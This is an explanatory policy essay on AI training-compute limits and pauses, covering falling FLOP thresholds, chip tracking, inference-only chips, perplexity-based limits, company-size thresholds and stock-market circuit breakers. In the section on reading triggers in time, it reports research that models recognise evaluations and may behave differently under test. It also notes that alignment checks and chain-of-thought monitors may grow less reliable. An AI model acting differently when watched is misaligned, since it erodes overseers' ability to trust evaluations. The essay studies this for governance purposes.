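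A limit of 10^25 FLOP might not have to fall straight away, because it is a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Grok 4's. If governments accept models as capable as Grok 4, they could keep the limit unchanged until a run of 10^25 FLOP can produce one. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, that would happen in early 2029 at a = 3 and in spring 2027 at a = 10. But developers could still distil smaller models from existing large ones, so the faster estimates of catch-up progress are relevant here.

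### When governments can no longer enforce the limit

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that training limits work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit remain safe. Better training methods threaten both conditions. If *a* is within his range of 3 to 60 a year, a limit that starts at 10^25 FLOP must fall to the level of the eight-chip computer after between 13 months and 4.2 years.

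Barnett did not make that calculation, and he gives no date for the end of enforcement. He thinks there are no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training what a model will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since researchers cannot unlearn a method, but thinks a state's refusal of inspections is reversible, since the state may change its mind.

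Distributed training, in which separate clusters work together over a network, could bring the date forward. A hundred of the eight-chip computers would perform 10^25 FLOP in a year if the connections between them didn't slow them down. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though Barnett warns that a skilled evader might hide these transfers.

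*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, gives a more optimistic assessment of tracking smaller clusters. Chips are easier to divert, for instance during transport, when an evader needs fewer of them, but the study finds no cluster size at which tracking breaks down. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and nobody could currently build a factory for frontier chips in secret. These are strong arguments for tracking new chips. Barnett agrees that this is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, so his view is closer to the study's than it first appears. Chips already sold are harder to track, and they matter more as the limit falls.

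Inspectors inside AI companies could check what happens on declared hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to the leading companies and letting them read internal messages, code and records of chip use. With this access, they could enforce detailed rules, such as limits on post-training. But they would not help against a secret cluster elsewhere, and they might learn efficient methods that their own governments could use if the agreement collapsed.

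In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who worked on the MIRI proposal, acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. He considers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as responses to violations. Barnett also thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases, and expects that leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own developers will follow through against others. This is plausible while a violation requires a huge data centre, but deterrence weakens as violations become harder to detect, because a state cannot credibly threaten to act against a computer it cannot find.

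### Whether a pause would slow the search for better methods

Researchers need compute for their experiments, so a limit might also slow the progress that makes the limit obsolete. In a 2025 study, Barnett tested this on 36 improvements to pretraining that developers used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and worked out the combined speed of the chips. He then counted how many of the 36 would have been possible under limits of different sizes.

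Even a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2 would have allowed about half of the algorithmic innovations studied, and so would a cap on hardware equal to eight H100s. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. A single run under a limit of 10^25 FLOP could use 250,000 times as much.

Nine of the improvements needed almost no computation because they only perform the same mathematics more efficiently, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware. Researchers developed ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, on machines with the combined speed of about 50 H100s. A strict limit on hardware would have prevented this work, even though a limit on training compute would not have.

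The compute behind such improvements has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, Barnett estimates that the median improvement in 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. The limit in the table above with a = 3, starting in January 2027, would fall to 10^24 FLOP in early 2029. It might then begin to hold back typical research, although a paper's total covers many experiments, each of which could still be below the limit.

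Barnett leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the actual compute use was higher than he estimates. He also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would look for ways to test their ideas with less of it. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

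Counting improvements also gives a minor one the same weight as the Transformer, which accounts for much of the total gain in efficiency. The Transformer took little compute to develop, which supports Barnett's conclusion. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that its advantage grows with scale. If so, developers under a low limit could not get the full benefit of some known methods, and efficiency might improve more slowly below the limit than it has at the frontier.

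This is why Barnett wants to restrict research directly if a pause has to last more than a few months. Inspectors could track the fairly small group of people who can advance the frontier and interview them about their work. This would fail if those people moved to a country that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Building the pause into chips

A pause can also work without a FLOP limit. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies use all their compute to run models for outside users, leaving none for training. This would be a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

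In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a longer version of this idea, the "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. While the new chips gradually replaced the existing ones, governments would register the existing chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Holliday said the new chips would restrict operations that training requires, and that manufacturers could also make them run only approved models.

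The most extreme inference-only chips have one model built permanently into their circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes such a chip from the company Taalas, which produces about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times as many as a general-purpose AI chip. These chips are a risky investment today because a better model may soon make the built-in one obsolete. A pause on new models would make the chips more attractive.

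The researchers also want to stop making training-capable chips because one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing chips. The online post *we need a hardware moratorium now* makes the related argument that nobody can recall a model once its parameters leak, while chips remain a physical choke point.

In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an essay that Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that the pause could last at least ten years, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They do not say what pace would be too fast, but this can be estimated. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If a dangerous successor needed ten times as much compute, training it with today's methods would take a million chips for five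 months. The table shows how long it would take before an evader with a hidden stock of similar chips could train it in the same five months.

| Hidden chips | Time at a = 3 | Time at a = 10 | Highest a that allows a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.0 |
| 100 | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.5 |

The standard estimate of efficiency gains, about 3x a year, is too high for a pause to last ten years in any row of the table. An evader who trained for four years instead of five months would have even more of an advantage, because the extra time is almost as good as having ten times as many chips. For the pause to last a decade, governments would need to find nearly every training-capable chip, or efficiency gains would have to slow to well below the usual estimates.

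Unlike a FLOP limit, the proposal would nearly stop the hidden stock of chips from growing. Chips that wore out would not be replaced, and evaders would no longer benefit from cheaper and faster ones. Eichengreen and colleagues would still allow training-capable chips for declared, transparent research in internationally governed facilities. But if that research produced more efficient training methods, its openness would help evaders too. A decade might also be long enough for somebody to find a way to train models on inference-only chips, though this would be very hard on chips with a single model built in.

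### Rival states and lost benefits

The usual political objection in the United States is that China would not stop. President Trump said in September that the US had to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for a similar reason: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

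Fithian and Holliday assume that the United States and China would both want a pause, even without trusting each other, as long as each could verify that the other was complying. Fithian points out that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. This makes it harder for China to overtake the United States in secret, but it also means Washington would be giving up the larger advantage. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while to encourage China to join, though the full ten years would require both countries.

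In their essay, the researchers describe the agreement as a repeated game, in which a state that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of future cooperation if caught. If that loss is ten times the gain, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 10%. The researchers concede that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide. A state might therefore have good reason to comply in the first year of the pause but not in the eighth.

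A pause would sacrifice the benefits of models that do not exist yet. Current models could continue to serve customers, and an analyst at SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that he did not expect "a material slowdown" in AI companies' growth. But running today's models on more chips may not produce a disease treatment that a more capable model would have found. Amodei cites such benefits in general terms and believes that companies can build AI safely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses the catastrophic scenarios altogether. Supporters of a hard limit answer that governments could resume development once it is safe, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent.

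A long pause could also protect today's leading companies, since nobody could train a better model to compete with them. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, are not certain that even slowing development would be worth the downsides. They would rather set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

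## Proposals to set the limit on the model or the company

A limit on training compute has to keep falling because it restricts the computation used to train a model, while governments worry about what the resulting model can do. Some newer proposals therefore limit the model itself, based on how well it predicts text or what it can do in tests. Others apply to every company above a certain size, whatever it trains. Both kinds respond to evidence that training compute predicts a model's abilities less well than it once did.

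### What can replace training compute

Sara Hooker made an early version of this case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which pointed to small models that beat much larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out seven months earlier and has more than 20 times as many parameters. Meta trained on far more text, so the gap in training compute is smaller. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about five times as much. Falcon was also inefficient for its time, so the comparison is weak evidence of the general rate of progress.

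Hooker's other point has held up better. Shortly before the first reasoning models came out, she argued that techniques applied after pretraining improve a model using little compute, so they barely add to the FLOP count. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted the thresholds to change with the range of models in use and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces its successful attempts, is now the most important of these techniques. Heim and Koessler estimated that post-training as a whole improves a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, while its measured training compute barely changed. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, so a threshold on cumulative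 compute captures more of it, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each extra FLOP of it improves a model. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, noted that pretraining followed public trends across many orders of magnitude, whereas reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that he still held his 2017 "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis that the amount of computation matters far more than clever methods.

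Inference compute can also replace training compute, because a model gets more problems right when it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) estimated that on some tasks, 10 to 100 times more inference compute could make up for cutting training compute about tenfold. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a small model with extra inference compute could outperform one 14 times its size on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pretraining helped more. The user pays for the extra compute with every question, which discourages mass use, but a small group that needs only a few dangerous answers could afford it.

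Distillation can take even less compute. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems, with worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP, and the resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on some mathematics tests. Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain the Qwen model, so fine-tuning added about 0.0003%. Distillation saved the researchers most of the compute needed to teach a model to reason, but they still needed a pretrained model to start from.

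These gains overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. Their combined effect is visible in GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5 (But GPT-6 Probably Won't)* (2025), Epoch AI explained that OpenAI could quickly improve a smaller model with more post-training, and that doing the same with a larger one would have taken more time and chips.

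Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary, and it seems to have been right. If OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 chips for five months, as Fithian's estimate suggests, the total would be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP even if the chips were no faster than H100s. That is roughly five times as much as GPT-5 took. The companies with the most training compute also have the most compute for reinforcement learning and inference, so the ranking of developers has changed less than the ranking of individual models. *ninety five theses on ai*, a list of policy arguments, calls training compute "an imperfect but robust proxy for model capability" and supports thresholds as a temporary way to pick out the leading laboratories for testing.

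This reply is a good defense of a threshold used as a first filter, which only has to find the right developers. It is a weaker defense of a hard limit, because a developer held to 10^26 FLOP in training can still put more compute into inference or have its model learn from a stronger one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers monitoring more inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms. It credits the focus on pretraining with keeping regulation fairly light and aimed at well-resourced companies instead of users. Monitoring inference could easily extend regulation to users, which is one reason to measure the model instead.

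### A limit on prediction error

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in an OpenAI post on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

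To measure perplexity, a developer runs the model on text that it did not see in training. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for N tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Log-perplexity is also the prediction error that pretraining reduces, so developers already compute it constantly.

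OpenAI published its values going back to GPT-3.5. The typical probability in the table is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
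| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| No model yet | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be, though the range in the last row is an obvious candidate. If log-perplexity is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to the power of 0.05, as in the earlier example of errors in company estimates, reaching that range takes about 5 to 9 times the effective compute of the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76.

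### Why a perplexity limit needs less recalibration

Better pretraining methods let developers build a more capable model under a fixed FLOP limit, but under a fixed perplexity limit they only reduce the compute needed to reach that limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a log-perplexity of 0.76 takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and that pretraining methods improve threefold a year. The table compares the two limits using the same exponent of 0.05.

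| Years from now | Lowest log-perplexity possible under a limit of 10^27 FLOP | Training compute needed to reach a limit of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 10^27 FLOP |
| 1 | 0.72 | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3 | 0.64 | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

After two years, a developer that obeyed the FLOP limit could train a model in the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. Regulators could prevent this by cutting the limit to a third of its previous value every year, but they would have to know the rate of progress, which a perplexity limit doesn't require.

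This advantage would matter most if progress became erratic. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models recently did in mathematics. An expert panel that revised a FLOP limit once a year could then find the limit a hundred times too high. A METR employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, is not sure that perplexity is the right measure. But he thinks it is much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute may be a very large part of any acceleration.

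However, a perplexity limit does not make small runs easier to detect. In the third year of the example, a developer can reach the limit with less than a twentieth of the original chips. An inspector looking for secret violations would still have to search for ever smaller clusters, just as they would under a falling FLOP limit.

### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses. The most damaging for a limit is that perplexity does not measure progress outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's value in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

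Ho's best guess is that efficiency, including post-training, improves tenfold a year, while the standard figure for pretraining alone is about threefold. If both were right, this gap would make a perplexity limit roughly 3.3 times looser every year in effective compute. That is better than a fixed FLOP limit, which would become ten times looser, but somebody would still have to tighten the perplexity limit.

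Values from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies train and test on different data and their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes of text. An equally good model with tokens of 4.4 bytes has to predict more text at each step, so its value is 0.88. With the exponent used above, it appears to have about a seventh of the first model's effective compute. A developer could therefore stay within a limit by choosing longer tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring error per byte rather than per token, which gives the same result for both models in this example.

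Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible when companies cooperate. OpenAI let it use the same test data, and Microsoft's models already split text in the same way as OpenAI's. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had not published any values when Mowshowitz covered the proposal. He called on it to do so, but acknowledged that securities law might prevent this until 14 December because the company had recently gone public.

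The choice of test data also raises doubts. OpenAI's published values measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code. Pachocki chose them because OpenAI relies on them most, but he admits that predicting code was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Training on more code in a similar style could lower the value without making a model much better at anything else. According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that OpenAI's measurement method may have shaped the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out data set is small. *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, adds that outsiders can't verify figures that come from private code.

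Another weakness Pachocki names is that perplexity does not correspond to any particular task. He says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value. Mowshowitz questions how much the lower perplexity had to do with the breakthrough in mathematics, since many things about the models were improving at once. A regulator that set the limit at 0.70 would know that models below it are probably more capable, but not whether a model at 0.72 is already dangerous or one at 0.65 is still safe.

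The last weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest prediction error a model can reach. It is above zero because text contains some real randomness, and smaller improvements mean more as models approach it. If one analyst assumes a floor of zero and the exponent of 0.05, and another assumes a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.15, they nearly agree about the step from 0.76 to 0.70, estimating that it takes 5.2 and 5.8 times more effective compute. For an equal step from 0.60 to 0.54, their estimates are 8 and 450 times. Developers could agree on a first limit without knowing the floor, but a series of limits fixed now would be largely guesswork.

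### The evolving limit

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on the proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to move past each successive threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would concern monitoring, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

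This limit could be loosened as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable, whereas a FLOP limit has to fall as training methods improve. Altman and Brockman don't say when to tighten theirs, although post-training can make a model more dangerous at the same perplexity. The other evaluations they propose using alongside perplexity might detect this. They also don't say how to measure human capabilities, or whether people who rely on AI would count as more capable.

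The idea still lacks the details needed to turn it into a pause clause. Pachocki's milestone has no agreed test, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he does not say who would verify that developers had met it. Diario TI similarly complains that Altman and Brockman name no first limit or penalty and give governments no specific role. The two say they want a shared standard because OpenAI's pause in September had "a real competitive cost" and the company could not tell whether other laboratories were being equally careful. A voluntary standard would reduce that problem only if developers believed each other's figures.

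### Amodei's five principles

On the same day, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI.

Risk assessments would be due when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it begins using the model internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, would check its safety practices with roughly the access of an employee. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying the government should be able to block commercial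 releases and internal training or use. A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days.

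A waiting period is also a fixed number that can become outdated. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.6 in 60 days and about 2 in 90. If progress becomes twice as fast, so that each month brings what two months did before, those factors rise to 2.4 and 3.8. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is already developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. The agency could adjust by using its power to extend the period.

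The fifth principle comes closest to a hard limit. Stanton quotes Amodei as wanting legislation to moderate "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry". Diario TI reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe the same power. Amodei proposes no specific values, but he welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common measure.

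He had given compute a larger role in June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), the essay proposed that models above a compute threshold be required to pass outside tests, and that the government be able to block deployment based on the results. The two positions are compatible, because compute could determine which models an agency tests and capability could determine whether training may continue.

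Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it has enough force. In a later post on thezvi, he writes that he cannot see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one. He also thinks the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

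Amodei and OpenAI differ most over who should decide. OpenAI hopes developers will adopt common standards, whereas Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. His argument applies especially to perplexity, because each developer currently chooses its own test data and measures its own models.

### Whether anyone can read the trigger in time

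Unlike a FLOP count, a model's perplexity and capabilities can't be measured until training is under way. By then the developer has spent much of the money and has a partly trained model that thieves could steal. Running 100,000 chips for five months at $3 per chip-hour costs about $1.1 billion. If the model reached a limit two thirds of the way through, its developer would have spent more than $700 million and would have a strong reason to argue that the limit was wrong.

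Perplexity is the easier of the two to predict. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final error on the company's internal code from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer could use the same method to plan a run that ends just before the limit, and a regulator could ask for the forecast in advance. Forecasts are less reliable when the training method is new, which is also when an unexpected jump is most likely.

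Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model's parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the prediction error quite quickly. A model that is safely above the limit a week before the end may therefore finish below it. A sensible rule would apply the limit to the expected final prediction error and leave a margin in case that estimate is wrong.

Capability tests are slower, and partly trained models are hard to test. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Pachocki expects newer models to recognise tests and training more often, and the main methods of checking alignment to become less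 reliable.

A reassuring test result is less convincing if the model recognised the test, although recognition does not prove that the model will hide its abilities. A perplexity measurement is less exposed to this problem because it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to ordinary text, and pretraining corrects any tendency to predict badly on purpose. The main risk with perplexity is that the developer will manipulate the result, since it chooses the tokens and the data. An agency could limit this risk by keeping its own secret test text and running the measurement itself.

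Outside checks will also depend on what companies are willing to reveal. METR's report found that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled, mostly because the company used its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI. An agency with the power to stop a training run would need all of that evidence.

### Thresholds for the whole company

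*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, would instead base a company's duties on characteristics of the whole company, such as its total spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks the paper considers come from how a company operates, including how well it protects its secrets and how it uses unreleased models, so they don't begin when a single training run passes a threshold.

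A spending threshold is also harder to avoid by rearranging the work. A company that splits a project into smaller runs, moves compute from training to inference, or distils a large model into a small one still pays for everything from the same budget. Ball objected that compute thresholds give developers a reason to keep runs small, and a spending threshold removes that reason.

A threshold set in dollars still goes out of date. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year, since Anthropic suggested a figure on that order for research or capital spending in July 2025. The table shows how much a FLOP threshold and a spending threshold would have to change after three years to serve each of a threshold's three possible purposes. It uses the rates given earlier: each year, methods improve three- to sixfold, the largest runs grow fivefold, and their cost grows 3.5-fold. It treats all research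 spending as spending on computation.

| What the threshold should keep marking | Change to a FLOP threshold | Change to a spending threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The same capability | Divide by 27 to 216 | Divide by 82 to 660 |
| The same distance from the largest runs | Multiply by 125 | Multiply by 43 |
| The same size of developer | Multiply by 3.3 | Multiply by 1.09 |

Spending measures a developer's size better than FLOP does, since only inflation erodes it. It also stays in the same position relative to the frontier somewhat longer. But it is a worse indicator of danger, because cheaper chips and better methods both reduce the cost of a given capability. Salaries and other expenses do not fall as chip prices do, so the last column overstates the size of the drift for a real research budget, but the direction is correct.

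If a company just under the threshold spent half of its $1 billion on chips at $3 an hour, it could buy about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for a training run above the American compute threshold. In three years, the same money would buy about three times as much. A spending threshold of this size would therefore miss some developers that California's compute test covers today.

California and New York measure a company's size by revenue, which is easier to audit than research spending because companies can classify research spending in different ways. At 2.8% inflation, a $500 million threshold loses only about a quarter of its real value in ten years. But a developer can train a powerful model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while it had no product. California's test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so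 a company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028.

Revenue thresholds are also hard to apply when an AI developer belongs to a larger group. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and Google's parent company has many businesses besides AI. If a law counts only the revenue of the subsidiary that trains the model, the owner can move staff and chips elsewhere in the group. If it counts the whole group's revenue, it may include a bank or carmaker that trains only modest models. California deals with the second problem by also requiring a training run above 10^26 FLOP. As such runs become cheaper, more high-revenue companies will pass the compute test, and revenue will increasingly determine who has the heavier duties.

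A company-level threshold suits duties that continue all year, such as security, incident reporting and access for embedded evaluators. It cannot be used to decide when to stop training, because a company that passes a $1 billion threshold in March is not necessarily doing anything more dangerous than it was in February. It also does not cover a small group that distils or steals a dangerous model. A government planning a pause could use company size to decide whose models an agency examines, but it would still need a limit on the models themselves.

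## Stock-market halts and computer export controls

Regulators had trouble with fixed numbers long before anyone proposed a limit on training compute. In October 1988, US exchanges adopted a rule to stop trading if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies' shares, fell by a set number of points. The US government also requires a licence to export computers above a set speed to certain countries. As share prices rose and computers got faster, these thresholds gradually came to cover smaller market falls and more ordinary computers than intended. The exchanges eventually replaced points with percentages, while the government kept raising its speed threshold.

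### From points to percentages

On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 508 points, or almost 23%. The markets nearly shut down the next day, as options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating and rumours spread that major firms had failed. A presidential task force concluded that it would be better to plan such halts in advance. The rule that followed, known as a circuit breaker, would stop all US trading in shares, options and index futures for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two more hours if it fell 400 points.

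The Dow then stood at about 2,100, so these triggers amounted to falls of 12% and 19%. The federal working group that recommended them expected regulators to review the point values every quarter to keep them near 12% and 20% of the Dow, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) report *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). But the point values stayed the same for eight years.

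| Date | First trigger | Share of the Dow | Second trigger | Share of the Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points | 12% | 400 points | 19% |
| July 1996 | 250 points | 4.5% | 400 points | 7% |
| January 1997 | 250 points | 3.7% | 400 points | 6.0% |
| February 1997 | 350 points | 5.2% | 550 points | 8.2% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 points | 4.5% | 550 points | 7.1% |

The first trigger shrank to less than a third of its original size relative to the Dow in a little over eight years, as the Dow grew by about 15% a year. If the largest AI training runs grow fivefold a year, a fixed compute threshold shrinks by the same proportion relative to them in about nine months.

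On 8 March 1996, the Dow fell by as much as 217 points during the day, 33 points short of the fall that would have stopped all trading for an hour. The fall was only 3.85%, and market officials told the SEC that trading had been orderly. The Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Rethinks Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers'* (1996) that a growing number of traders, investors and academics considered the limits outmoded. A separate rule restricted some computerised trading after a move of only 50 points, which by January 1997 was 0.7% of the index.

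The SEC pressed the exchanges to act, and they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points from February 1997. Restoring the original percentages would have required about 800 and 1,270 points. Even this smaller increase met resistance. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval To Proposed Rule Changes* (1997) describes a letter from Edward Markey, a member of Congress, who was concerned that the market could now fall further than the 508 points of the 1987 crash before the second halt. The SEC replied that 508 points had been 22.6% of the index in 1987, whereas 550 points was now 8.2%. The new trigger was far stricter than the original in percentage terms, but it looked dangerously lax because people remembered the crash in points.

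The raised triggers had been in place for less than nine months when the Dow reached them. On 27 October 1997, after steep falls in Asian markets, the Dow was down 350 points by 2:36 p.m. and trading stopped for half an hour. Prices fell quickly after it resumed, and at 3:30 p.m. the Dow reached the second trigger, which ended the day's trading 30 minutes early. The index closed down 554 points, or 7.18%, which would not have stopped trading under the original percentages.

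SEC staff interviewed the most active firms, and all of them said the first trigger was too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Most firms had their traders wait out the first halt. One firm lost more than $1 million because the early close kept it from getting out of an options position. The Dow rose 4.7% the next day.

In April 1998, the SEC (1998) approved triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%. The New York Stock Exchange converted them into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month, so traders still knew the exact number in advance. If the Dow grew 15% a year, a 10% trigger would shrink only to about 9.7% by the end of a quarter.

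Percentage triggers removed the drift, but regulators still had to decide how large a fall should stop trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes, and some shares briefly traded at one cent. There was no market-wide halt because the fall did not reach the 10% trigger, which in any case did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Regulators then approved lower triggers of 7%, 13% and 20%, which took effect in 2013 and are still in use. They apply to the S&P 500, a broader index, and the exchanges recalculate them every day. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends the trading day. Regulators also limited price moves in individual shares, since a collapse in a few of them may barely move a market-wide index.

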